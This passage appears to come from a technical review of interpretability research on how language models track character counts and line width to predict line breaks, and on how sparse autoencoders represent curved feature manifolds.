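This wouldn't work if the count and the width were lengths along one direction, because the matrices could only scale them and the score would be a multiple of i · k. The table compares the scores, using a circle that turns once every 150 characters and a rotation of 8 characters.

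| Count | Width | Characters remaining | Circle, not rotated | Circle, rotated by 8 | Line, i · k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 | 50 | 24 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 1,300 |
| 34 | 50 | 16 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 1,700 |
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2,500 |
| 42 | 100 | 58 | −0.76 | −0.50 | 4,200 |
| 92 | 100 | 8 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 9,200 |

On the rotated circle, both cases with 8 characters remaining get the top score. On the straight line, a count of 42 scores twice as high when the width is 100 as when it is 50, even though 58 characters remain instead of 8.

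The comparison somewhat understates what a linear representation can do. Activations usually also have a fixed component, which a head could use to compute i − k, the character count minus the line width. This score rises as the line of text fills up. But for any given width it rises at a constant rate, so it can't peak at a chosen distance before the end of the line, whereas the scores of Haiku's boundary heads do.

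Gurnee and colleagues found the rotation in the head's weights. They trained 150 probes for line width to match the 150 for character count, then multiplied both sets by the head's matrices. The archival version of their paper reports that before the multiplication, each count probe was most similar to the width probe with the same value, but the cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25. The two quantities therefore lie in largely different directions, and the head has to align them as well as rotate them. After the multiplication, the similarity reached almost 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. The matrices of a random head from the same layer produced almost no pattern.

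### Sliding a rippled curve along itself

Haiku's count lies on a rippled curve rather than a single circle, so the head needs a linear map that moves every point the same distance along that curve. Gurnee and colleagues use their toy model of 150 positions to show why a curve made of waves has such a map:

1. In 150 dimensions, give every position the same pattern of entries, shifted along by one place for each step. A matrix that moves all the entries along by one place then turns each position's vector into the next one's.
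2. The table of similarities between positions looks the same after this shift. The shift therefore never mixes waves that complete different numbers of cycles. It only rotates the cosine and sine of each wave within their own plane.
3. Removing the faster waves doesn't affect how the shift acts on the slower ones, so the map still takes each position to the next one in the five dimensions that remain.

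In five dimensions, moving forward by ε characters rotates the one-cycle pair of waves by θε and the two-cycle pair by 2θε, and leaves the constant unchanged. The score follows the toy model's similarity formula, with φ = θ(k − i − ε), so it has a sharper peak than a single circle's score but also some ringing. The ringing does little harm because turning scores into attention weights exaggerates the differences between high and low scores.

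Haiku's curve has two ends and gets coarser at higher counts, so no map can shift it along itself exactly. But the similarities in the boundary head are almost 1, which suggests that an approximate shift is good enough for the comparison.

### Why one boundary head is not enough

A head whose response has a single peak responds equally on both sides of it. If the response peaked with 11 characters remaining, for example, it would be the same with 5 remaining as with 17, although a ten-character word fits only with 17. Gurnee and colleagues found this problem in one of Haiku's boundary heads, whose output is similar at 5 and 17 characters remaining.

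Haiku has several boundary heads in the same layer, each with a different rotation. Of the three the researchers studied closely, the first head's output changes most when between 0 and 10 or between 15 and 20 characters remain, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each output stays close to a single line, moving one way along it and then back. Because the three outputs change at different times and in different directions, their sum is a curve in two dimensions, and the possible counts of remaining characters are evenly spaced along it.

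The counting heads combine in a similar way. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers predicted that others were needed to produce the output's curvature, and then found them. Similar sets of about three heads also appear in other layers.

To check that Haiku uses this two-dimensional code, they repeated the two tests run on the character count. As before, removing the subspace did substantial damage only when the next token was a line break. Swapping in the average for a different number of characters remaining changed how strongly the model predicted a line break, though again only in the "aluminum" prompt.

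In a follow-up, *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found the same comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct when they asked it to write sentences with a given number of words. Three heads in one layer respond to the target length as the sentence approaches its end. One responds most strongly fairly early, one in the middle and one just before the last word. The heads share keys, a common design for saving memory, so any difference in how they compare position with length must come from their queries.

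Dunefsky and colleagues also gave the model random strings of equal length between quotation-style marks, and found that it stores the string length at each closing mark, much as Haiku stores the line width at line breaks. They replaced the activations at the closing marks of two strings of 30 to 50 characters with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then tended to end a third string near the shorter length, even though that length was not in the prompt. For two of the three attention heads, the query for each position was most similar to the key for a string of about that length, and the similarities showed ringing. The patching experiment gives more direct evidence of where a model stores its target length than the Haiku study does.

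The same heads also seem to be active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. This evidence is weaker because the researchers searched for text on which the heads' outputs resembled their outputs near the end of a sentence, then selected examples by hand.

### Checking whether the next word fits

The boundary heads respond in the same way whatever the next word is. In the "aluminum" prompt, a feature in a later layer combines its two strongest inputs, a feature for saying "aluminum" and one for being near the end of the line. It is active when the next word would take the line past its limit, and it makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. It has more influence on the output than any other feature in the graph. Haiku also has features that are active when the next word only just fits, and these make a line break less likely.

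Gurnee and colleagues then looked at the geometry about 90% of the way through the model. They averaged the activations for each number of characters remaining, from 1 to 15, and separately for each length of the next token. The two sets of averages lie in almost perpendicular subspaces and are only slightly curved. Suppose each set were a straight line, with i characters remaining represented as i · p and a next token of length j as j · q, where p and q are perpendicular directions of length one. The model's vector would then contain

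i · p + j · q

and its dot product with q − p would be j − i. The word is too long when this is positive. In the "aluminum" prompt, 8 characters remain and the word needs 9 even without its full stop, so the result is 1. For "tin", which needs 4, it is −4. One dot product and a threshold are enough to make the decision. In geometric terms, a flat boundary separates the cases where the model should break the line from those where it should continue. (Gurnee and colleagues print the condition for breaking the line as i − j ≥ 0, but with their definitions this means that the word fits.)

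Any two different directions would allow a suitable dot product, but perpendicular directions keep an error in one quantity from looking like a change in the other. If the model added both quantities along the same direction, it could recover only their sum, i + j, which could be the same for a long word with little room and a short word with plenty.

The researchers fitted the boundary to the averages and tested it on individual tokens. It separated tokens followed by a line break from the others with an AUC of 0.91, which means that, given one random token of each kind, it ranked the two correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors arise because the averages used the word that actually followed, while Haiku has to rely on its own guesses about the next word. The result shows that the information is available in a form that is easy to use. The researchers didn't report an intervention on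 this geometry, as they did for the count and the characters remaining, so the evidence that Haiku decides this way comes mainly from the features.

The mechanism the researchers describe for Haiku's line breaks depends on only one candidate for the next word, the most likely one. A perfect predictor would add up the probabilities of all the words that don't fit and give the total to the line break. If "aluminum" had a probability of 70% and didn't fit, and "tin" had 30% and did, it would predict a line break with 70% probability and "tin" with 30%. Haiku doesn't seem to do this. The researchers found that its predictions at the end of a line were quite different from its predictions for the same text without line breaks.

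After a line ends, the room left on it is a clue to the next word. If a line ends with 8 characters left, the next word and the space before it must take up at least 9, which rules out "tin" but not "aluminum". Haiku has a group of features that respond to how much room was left on the line that just ended.

### Misleading the counting heads

If the model measures lines by attending to line breaks, drawing that attention elsewhere should disrupt its predictions. Gurnee and colleagues looked for other text on which the counting heads are active. They found that some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a changed section in the output of git, a program that tracks changes to files. Counting from a point other than the line break can make sense there.

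The researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the lines. This divided the heads' attention between the line break and the "@@" and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. They then tried 180 pairs of characters, half of them a repeated character, in the same places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely next token. The few with a large effect were mostly pairs that separate or enclose things in code, such as "||", ">>" and "}}". Repeating a character made no clear difference.

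The pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt the prediction more. This supports the account, but it is a correlation on one prompt. Code symbols might also shift the model's predictions toward a different kind of document, with different rules for line breaks.

These heads attend backward from a line break, so an "@@" that distracts them must be in a completed line, where it should make the line seem shorter. This could weaken a boundary head's response rather than bring the next line break forward, as one might expect. If the width seems smaller than the current count, a head whose response peaks just before the limit is already past its peak. The researchers don't test this explanation, but it would fit the rotated comparison better than it would fit a score that keeps rising.

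When Haiku was asked directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, adding "@@" to one of them could also change its answer, regardless of the order of the options. When the part after the "@@" was longer than the other text, Haiku chose the other text as shorter. This would be expected if the model started measuring at the "@@".

### How several earlier lines give one width

The largest gap in the account is that it doesn't explain how Haiku combines the lengths of earlier lines to estimate the line width. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it might use the longest line so far or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. The longest line is the better estimate, because no line can exceed the width and most fall short of it. In the Gettysburg Address example, the first two lines average 37 characters, but the third has 39. The boundary heads might also do some of the combining,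 since they compare the count with each earlier line break separately.

Results from Llama-3.1-8B suggest that this step matters. Todd and colleagues found that its average error was 32.9 characters when it had only one to three earlier lines, compared with 13.5 overall. Even one earlier line usually narrows the width to a range about as long as a word, and after training on the task, the same model's error in these short contexts fell to 6.8. The original model therefore made poor use of the available information, perhaps partly because it had not yet recognised, after so few lines, that the text had a fixed width.

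It is also unclear how a model handles uncertainty in its count. Todd and colleagues trained Llama so that its count followed a cleaner helix, which reduced the error to 7.3 characters. But when they copied only the position on that helix into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. A noisy count may not be the main problem, or the model may read the count along other directions. The second explanation has some support, because removing the three directions of the fitted helix had little effect at ordinary widths, while removing the top three principal components of the count raised the error sharply.

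Words of several tokens are harder to explain than "aluminum". The model needs the length of the whole word to decide whether it fits, before it has produced the first piece, but the geometry that Gurnee and colleagues found represents only the length of the next token. They acknowledge that another mechanism must be involved. They also leave open what happens when several words of different lengths are about equally likely, when the line width changes partway through a document, and when the text contains markup such as a link or a footnote command.

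## Counting curves in open models and small transformers

Only Anthropic can inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, so other researchers have looked for the same structure in models with public weights. The broadest attempt, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky, T-Tech, February 2026), covers models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. An unfinished draft from January, HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), named only Llama-3.1-8B and contained no results, although its summary began to describe a finding contrary to Anthropic's. The February version's findings mostly match Anthropic's.

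### Which models break lines correctly

Sinii and Balagansky took 1,000 web documents without line breaks and wrapped them at 150 characters. They measured how often a model's most likely next token contained a line break where one belonged. GPT-2-XL, the best of the GPT-2 models, scored 19.7%. Pythia-410m scored 63.8% with about a quarter as many parameters, and Gemma-2-9B scored 77.9%.

Model size matters within some families, and Pythia-160m, for example, scored only 36.1%. But size can't explain the gap between GPT-2 and Pythia, which Sinii and Balagansky attribute to the training text. This is plausible, since Pythia's training data includes source code, emails and court opinions, but they didn't test it by varying the data. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work that identified predicting line breaks in fixed-width text as one of about 400 skills in a Pythia model with just 70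 million parameters.

The accuracy score doesn't count line breaks predicted in the wrong places, so a model that predicted one after every word would get 100%. Todd and colleagues found that the first line break Llama-3.1-8B predicted came too early 33.9% of the time.

### A later and blurrier count

Sinii and Balagansky trained a linear probe at each layer to find the character count. They then took the layer with the best probe, averaged its activations for each count, and applied PCA to the averages. The accuracies given for Gemma-3-4B and GPT-2 are the ranges for their model families.

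| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in first three components | Line-break accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% | 64–75% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% | 12–20% |

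Todd and colleagues later got similar results for Llama-3.1-8B, with an R² of 0.86 at the same layer and 96.8% of the variance in three components.

Haiku's probe already had an R² of 0.985 after layer 1, whereas the probes for these models all peak after the first two layers. They are also much less precise, with typical errors of about 20 characters for Llama-3.1-8B and 16 for Gemma-2-9B, compared with about 5 for Haiku. These errors are inferred from the R² scores, given that every line has the same width and all counts are therefore about equally common. Three components usually capture nearly all the variance in these models, while Gurnee and colleagues used six to capture 95% in Haiku. The lower precision may explain the smaller number of components, because in their toy model a blurrier code needs fewer waves.

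Using a single width may partly explain the later peaks. If every line is 150 characters wide, the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the count, so a probe can't distinguish the two. Haiku computes the count first and the characters remaining later, and a probe that peaks in layer 11 or 18 may be reading a quantity like the second. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by wrapping their text at many widths.

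A model may still break lines poorly even when a probe can read the count from it. The probe works about equally well on Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, but the larger model gets far more line breaks right. Gemma-3-4B has a poor probe score even though its model family does well at the task. Probe scores don't measure how well a model estimates the line width or compares the count with it.

Sinii and Balagansky also looked for dictionary features that respond to the count. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2, the 20 features that varied most with position peaked at counts across almost the whole line. In Llama and Gemma, the subspace spanned by the selected features contained nearly all of the curve. This test is more lenient than the one on Haiku, where researchers rebuilt the curve from each feature's actual activation.

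### A period about as long as the line

When Sinii and Balagansky plotted the averages on the first two components, the points moved around the centre as the count rose. They measured the average turn per character, then fitted a steady rotation to find its period. The table also gives the total turn over the 149 steps.

| Model | Average turn per character | Total turn | Fitted period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
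| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94° | 289° | 154.7 characters |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.90° | 283° | 154.2 characters |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.76° | 262° | 155.1 characters |
| GPT-2 | 1.82° | 271° | 177.1 characters |

The fitted period in the stronger models is close to the line width. This is a reason to doubt that the period is a property of the models, because PCA tends to produce waves from smooth data (the horseshoe effect).

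For a small example, take five points in four dimensions, where each step goes one unit in a completely new direction: (0,0,0,0), (1,0,0,0), (1,1,0,0), (1,1,1,0) and (1,1,1,1). Nothing in this sequence repeats. PCA gives the points these coordinates:

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First component | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.97 |
| Second component | 0.44 | −0.17 | −0.54 | −0.17 | 0.44 |

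The first component follows half a cycle of a cosine and the second follows a full cycle. Together they account for 84% of the variance, and plotting one against the other gives a U shape called the horseshoe. If the sequence had 150 points, the curve would turn about 233° around the centre. A steady rotation fitted to it would have a period of about 184 steps, even though the sequence has no period.

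The waves appear because the distance between two points depends only on how many steps apart they are. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the same symmetry explains why the months form a circle. The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (hardmath123, 2020) shows that even a random walk of 200 steps in 1,024 dimensions looks like a spiral after PCA. It also describes two cases, one in human genetics and one in neural network training, where researchers found such waves in real data and others later traced them to PCA.

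The curves measured in the open models look much like horseshoes. GPT-2 barely predicts line breaks, and only 58% of its steps go in the main direction, yet its curve turns about as far as the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, a steady turn of 1.94° per character would give a period of 186 characters, but the fit gives 155. They differ because the angle changes faster in the middle of the line than near its ends, as it does on a horseshoe. The match isn't exact, since a horseshoe made of these two cosines can turn at most 270°, and the Llama and Qwen curves turn slightly more.

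Sinii and Balagansky also report that the curve runs clockwise in some models and counterclockwise in others. This difference has no meaning, because the sign of each principal component is arbitrary, and flipping one axis reverses the direction.

Wrapping the documents at other widths would be a good test. A real period of 155 characters should stay the same when the lines are 300 characters wide, while a horseshoe would stretch to fit the new range.

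### What the objection weakens

The objection mainly affects conclusions based on the shape of a plot, such as how many turns a curve has, what its period is and whether to call it a helix. Karkada and colleagues predict that smooth sequences trace Lissajous curves, the figures made by plotting one wave against another of a different frequency, on any two principal components. Even word embeddings of calendar years form these curves, so a model could have one without using it to count.

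Todd and colleagues' fit to an ideal helix has a related weakness. They read Llama's activations with three probes trained to output a cosine, a sine and the count. Any representation from which probes can read these three values will look like a helix when plotted this way.

According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), when PCA produces false waves, each component usually has its own frequency and the slower waves explain more variance. The short periods in GPT-J's number vectors are harder to explain this way, because smoothness alone would not make a period of 10 stand out among the integers from 0 to 360. The period-100 circle is more doubtful because it makes only one turn over the numbers in the fit, roughly as the counting curves do.

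Ablations don't depend on what the curve looks like. Todd and colleagues disrupted Llama's line breaks by removing the top three components of its count, but removing three random directions had little effect. PCA determined which components they removed, but it can't make the model depend on them. The objection also doesn't apply to the tests in which Gurnee and colleagues replaced Haiku's count.

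The evidence that Haiku's boundary heads rotate the count is also unaffected, because it comes from multiplying probes by the heads' weights. Dunefsky and colleagues likewise compared queries and keys directly in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and found that the keys for different kinds of length correspond closely. They matched each length in one kind of prompt, such as DNA sequences, to the length with the most similar key in another, such as requests for a sentence of a given number of words. The matched lengths followed a straight line with an r² of 0.93 to 0.97.

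### Brackets, tables and the size of numbers

Other quantities that a model might track give mixed results. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied five of them in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. As in the line-break studies, they trained probes and applied PCA to the average activation for each value. For numeric magnitude, they grouped numbers by power of ten, so 10 and 99 count as the same value. The probe scores below are for text outside the training set.

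| Quantity | Values | Probe score | Components needed for 90% of the variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table column | 0–8 | 98–100% | 1 |
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53–57% | 1 |
| Indentation in Python code | 0–5 | 94–95% | usually 2–3 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 75–82% | 1–4 |
| Numeric magnitude | 0–8 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that table columns and bracket depth have clean one-dimensional curves like Haiku's. But if one component holds over 90% of the variance, the averages lie close to a straight line. Haiku's character-count curve bends through several dimensions, so no single component would probably hold that much of its variance.

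The result for brackets is especially weak. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction and only depth 0 stands apart, so the main component may largely separate text outside brackets from text inside them. The bracket probes got at least 99% of their training examples right but little more than half of the new ones. The result for table columns is stronger, since the probes worked almost perfectly on new tables.

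Numeric magnitude showed no orderly curve in any of the three models. This doesn't contradict the helix in GPT-J, because grouping numbers by power of ten would hide any circle for the last digit.

Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean curves appear when a model can compute a value from the current token alone. This explanation is hard to accept for the two cases where they found clean curves, because the same bracket can appear at any depth and the same divider in any column.

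They also measured how much each attention head "twists" the values by comparing the distances between the averages before and after applying the head's query matrix. The highest score for indentation was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and at most 0.33 in the Gemma models. Qwen's strongest heads kept indentation levels roughly in order, but not numeric magnitudes. These scores don't test for the mechanism in Haiku, where a head rotates one quantity to line up with another, because a pure rotation leaves all distances unchanged and would score zero.

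In their patching test, Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's position along the top three components with that of a token with a different value. Probe accuracy fell sharply, while patching along random directions usually made almost no difference. The workshop abstract says that this "causally confirms" the role of the subspaces, but the full paper acknowledges that it did not test the models' output. The drop in probe accuracy is also expected, since the probe distinguished between those same values.

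*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports orderly arrangements of digits, months and size adjectives ("tiny" to "gigantic") in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each set occupies its own subspace, so the model doesn't seem to have one general direction for order.

### A curve that forms during training

These studies all examined models after training. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, instead followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines in synthetic text with a single fixed line width. Its line-break predictions became accurate in a sudden phase change, at the same time as a curve for the character count appeared. By contrast, the circuit in Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network formed well before accuracy jumped.

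Chaudhari removed the character-count subspace at different points in training. Early on, this had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, removing it raised the loss more and more and made the network less likely to predict a line break. This is better evidence than a series of plots because it connects the curve's growth to the network's performance.

Chaudhari describes the phase change as an escape from a saddle, a region where the loss is nearly flat in most directions and falls in only a few. Training can stall there until it moves along one of those few. Consistent with this, the updates to the attention weights were concentrated in a few dimensions, and the loss briefly curved downward along one direction. Starting the network with smaller weights delayed the phase change.

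Because there is only one line width, the network could learn a fixed limit, whereas Haiku has to compare the count with a width that varies between documents. The experiment therefore shows how a count can form, but not how a model learns to rotate it.

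## What sparse autoencoders recover from a curve

Each of the ten dictionary features for Haiku's character count is active on one stretch of the line. This pattern could come from Haiku itself, or a sparse autoencoder or crosscoder could produce it from any curve. Experiments on artificial data, where researchers know the true shape, help distinguish these explanations.

### A circle with 4, 8 or 24 features

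A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation x by adding up dictionary directions, each multiplied by an activity that is zero or positive. In the classic version, training minimises

loss = |x − reconstruction|² + λ · (sum of the activities)

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Other versions limit how many dictionary features can be active at once.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points from a circle of radius 1. Four features are enough to reconstruct the whole circle, one for each end of two perpendicular axes. With only these four, a point at 45° needs an activity of 0.71 from each of two features, or 1.41 in total. An added feature pointing at 45° can produce the same point alone with an activity of 1, which lowers the sparsity penalty without improving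 the reconstruction.

With n evenly spaced features, the two nearest a point can reconstruct it exactly, and their activations sum to tan(π/n)/(π/n) on average. The table also gives the largest error when only one feature can be active at a time.

| Features | Arc on which each is active | Average sum of activities | Largest error with one active feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 180° | 1.27 | 0.71 |
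| 8 | 90° | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| 24 | 30° | 1.01 | 0.13 |

The sum can't fall below 1, so going from 4 features to 8 achieves about four fifths of the possible reduction. Michaud and colleagues' autoencoders behaved much like this. With more features available, they covered the circle with shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features. Tiling is favored more strongly when only one feature can be active at a time, because extra features then improve the reconstruction itself.

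Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved a general version of the 45° example in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. If points are spread evenly over a sphere in a subspace of two or more dimensions, and the dictionary has one feature per axis, then adding any other direction in the subspace reduces the minimum achievable loss, provided λ isn't too large. The proof assumes the best possible activities for every point, whereas a real autoencoder has to compute them with a simple encoder.

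### When a curve uses up the dictionary

Michaud and colleagues' concern is that features spent on tiling a common curve are not available for rarer concepts. Suppose an autoencoder has N dictionary features to divide among many concepts. Concept i occurs in a fraction pᵢ of activations, and Lᵢ(n) is the loss on it when it has n features. If each feature serves only one concept, and the concepts lie in perpendicular subspaces, training comes down to choosing the numbers nᵢ that minimise

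Σ pᵢ · Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

A concept that is simply present or absent needs one feature and gains nothing from a second. If every concept were like this, the N features would go to the N most common concepts. The loss on a curve can keep falling, and Michaud and colleagues assume that it falls as n^(−β). They also assume that the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^(−(1+α)). At the best allocation, moving a feature from one concept to another brings no gain, which gives

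nᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

If α is smaller than β, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, most of the features go to the common curves, and this number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary 100 times as large finds only about 25 times as many concepts. A single curve can cause this. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a curve, and β was much smaller than α, an autoencoder with 100 million features found just 3 million concepts.

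Nobody knows α or β for a real language model. Michaud and colleagues measured how often features activate in two autoencoders for Gemma 2. Frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, and they suggest from this that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the exponent is −(1+α), so the measured exponents would make α negative and put the autoencoders in the harmless regime. They also warn that tiling itself would distort the frequencies.

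To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial spheres. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 features. But when the points varied in length as well as direction, the autoencoders stopped improving at about two features per dimension, one for each end of each axis. They consider this case more realistic, and probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling.

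The encoder is a likely reason for the difference. A feature is active when its dot product with the activation passes a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.97, a feature is active only within 15° of its direction for points of length 1, within 61° at length 2, and never at length 0.5. Narrow features therefore work poorly when lengths vary, even though by Dalili and Mahdavi's argument they are still better in principle.

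Fine tiling would also leave many dictionary features pointing in nearly the same direction as a neighbour. Michaud and colleagues found few such features in the Gemma 2 autoencoders. Some autoencoders had between 10 and 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined, these neighbours were never active. In the image model Inception-v1, a larger share of features had close neighbours, though these may be duplicates. The check can only detect fine tiling, since a circle needs at least about 26 features before neighbours reach a similarity of 0.97. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders waste features in this way.

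### The character count in dictionaries of different sizes

Gurnee and colleagues tested this on a real curve by comparing crosscoders of different sizes trained on Haiku. The character-count features covered very similar stretches in each, including the wider stretches at higher counts. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the pattern. Evenly spaced features on a circle have no such anchor, so you can rotate them and get another set that is just as good.

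They did find some splitting. Three features are all active at counts of about 20 to 45, but one is active whatever the line width, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active near the end of the line. These features split by a second variable, line width, and don't divide the count more finely.

The comparison is good evidence that larger dictionaries don't keep subdividing this curve. It is weaker evidence that Haiku itself uses the stretches as units, because a method with a consistent bias would also give consistent results. Individual neurons give better evidence on that point because they can be studied without a dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports neurons in Gemma 3 4B whose activity peaks at particular character positions, in layers where the averages form a spiral. Gemma therefore has some units that respond to particular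 parts of the count, although silencing neurons in these layers made its line breaks only slightly less accurate.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) names the possible outcomes for a curve that lies in a k-dimensional subspace.

- **Subspace capture:** a fixed group of at most k dictionary features reconstructs every point on the curve to within a small error. The same features are active everywhere, and their activities vary smoothly along the curve.
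- **Shattering:** different parts of the curve activate almost entirely different features.
- **Dilution:** the sets of active features overlap a good deal, but no group of k features is enough.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible when the dictionary contains k features that span the subspace, the reconstruction error is low, and every pair of features in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a six-dimensional curve like Haiku's, that limit is 0.09, which is very strict for a large dictionary. The proof also assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the activities.

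On artificial mixtures of circles, helices and other shapes, a sparse autoencoder captured the shapes best when about four features could be active at once. With fewer, it shattered the shapes, and with many more it diluted them.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. For concepts such as age, temperature, colour and weekday, they added dictionary features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Reconstruction kept improving well past k features before levelling off. Even a dictionary that spans the subspace efficiently should need a few more than k, because feature activities can't be negative, but the excess was large enough that they placed current autoencoders in the dilution regime, between capture and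 shattering.

They also plotted the activity of individual features. For calendar years, most autoencoders learned some features for the decade and others for the last digit. A last-digit feature is active every ten years, so its active years are scattered along the timeline, but it covers a short stretch of a circle of period 10. The curve may therefore look fragmented partly because the autoencoder has separated two parts of a number code, much like the digit circles that Levy and Geva found.

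For weekdays, the features were selective for individual days. Bhalla and colleagues count this as shattering, but separate features for each day may describe the model accurately, since Gupta and colleagues found that the same model treats the weekdays as seven separate states.

If an autoencoder has split a curve among several features, researchers can try to reassemble it. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. Both patterns can indicate a shared curve, because features that span a subspace are active together, while features on separate stretches of the curve rarely are. The model found groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions,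 as Engels and colleagues had done, worked much worse in a small comparison on three concepts. Bhalla and colleagues describe such regrouping as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

### Two views of one object, at different prices

Gurnee and colleagues see the dictionary features and the curve as two views of the same count, and they describe the computation both ways. You can describe a boundary head by listing how strongly each count feature interacts with each line-width feature, or by saying that the head rotates one curve to line up with the other.

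The second description is much shorter than the first, which would be a table of 100 interactions if the count and the width had ten features each. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax", meaning that the features describe the model accurately but in more pieces than necessary. The same may be true of the lookup features for addition, if they are pieces of a simpler structure.

Finding the curve also takes work, because researchers need to know which variable to vary and have data in which they can measure it. This is feasible for a character count, but Gurnee and colleagues had no such description for the steps that predict the next word, and relied on features alone there.

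The researchers had tried probes and patching alone, partly to test whether they needed features. Their lack of progress is the best evidence for starting with features. They mixed up the character count and the line width, and they didn't expect the model to represent the width only at line breaks. They also began with probes that read a single direction, which can score well even when the representation is a curve.

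The researchers saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks. They could not tell these features apart by reading the text that activated them, only by measuring them on text wrapped at known widths. The features gave them an idea of what to look for, but they needed this controlled experiment to identify it. This is one team's experience with one task, and a team that already suspected a curve might have managed without the features.

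### Autoencoders built for whole subspaces

Gurnee and colleagues called for methods that find such shapes automatically, and several groups proposed some in 2026. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into regions, each with its own few directions of variation. Other methods keep the sparse autoencoder but replace its single directions with larger units.

Dalili and Mahdavi's version of the sparse autoencoder groups directions and applies sparsity to whole groups, so an active group can use several directions without reducing sparsity. They prove that, for a single concept spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution uses one group that spans the concept's subspace. In Mistral-7B, one group represented all twelve months as a ring in calendar order, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder spread them over many features.

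Dalili and Mahdavi also tested ten families of words in GPT-2, including numbers, months and colours. For each family, they chose one group of six directions, or up to six ordinary features, and trained a classifier to tell which member of the family was present. Classifiers using the groups reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary autoencoder. With 24 directions, the gap was smaller, at 94.8% compared with 86.7%. The groups preserved the model's predictions slightly less well, scoring 98.7% where ordinary autoencoders scored at least 99.6%. The accuracies are averaged over the families, so it isn't clear how well the method does on numbers.

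*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2026) uses units that respond to a weighted sum of squared dot products. On a circle in the plane of u and v, (u · x)² + (v · x)² is the same at every point, so one unit can respond to the whole circle. In Qwen 3.5, they found a unit that responds to calendar years, but the years lay along several overlapping lines instead of a single curve. Units trained with different settings matched only 15 to 50% of the time, but the subspaces they covered together agreed by more than 90% when the settings were similar. The subspace may therefore be a more reliable finding than any one unit. Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

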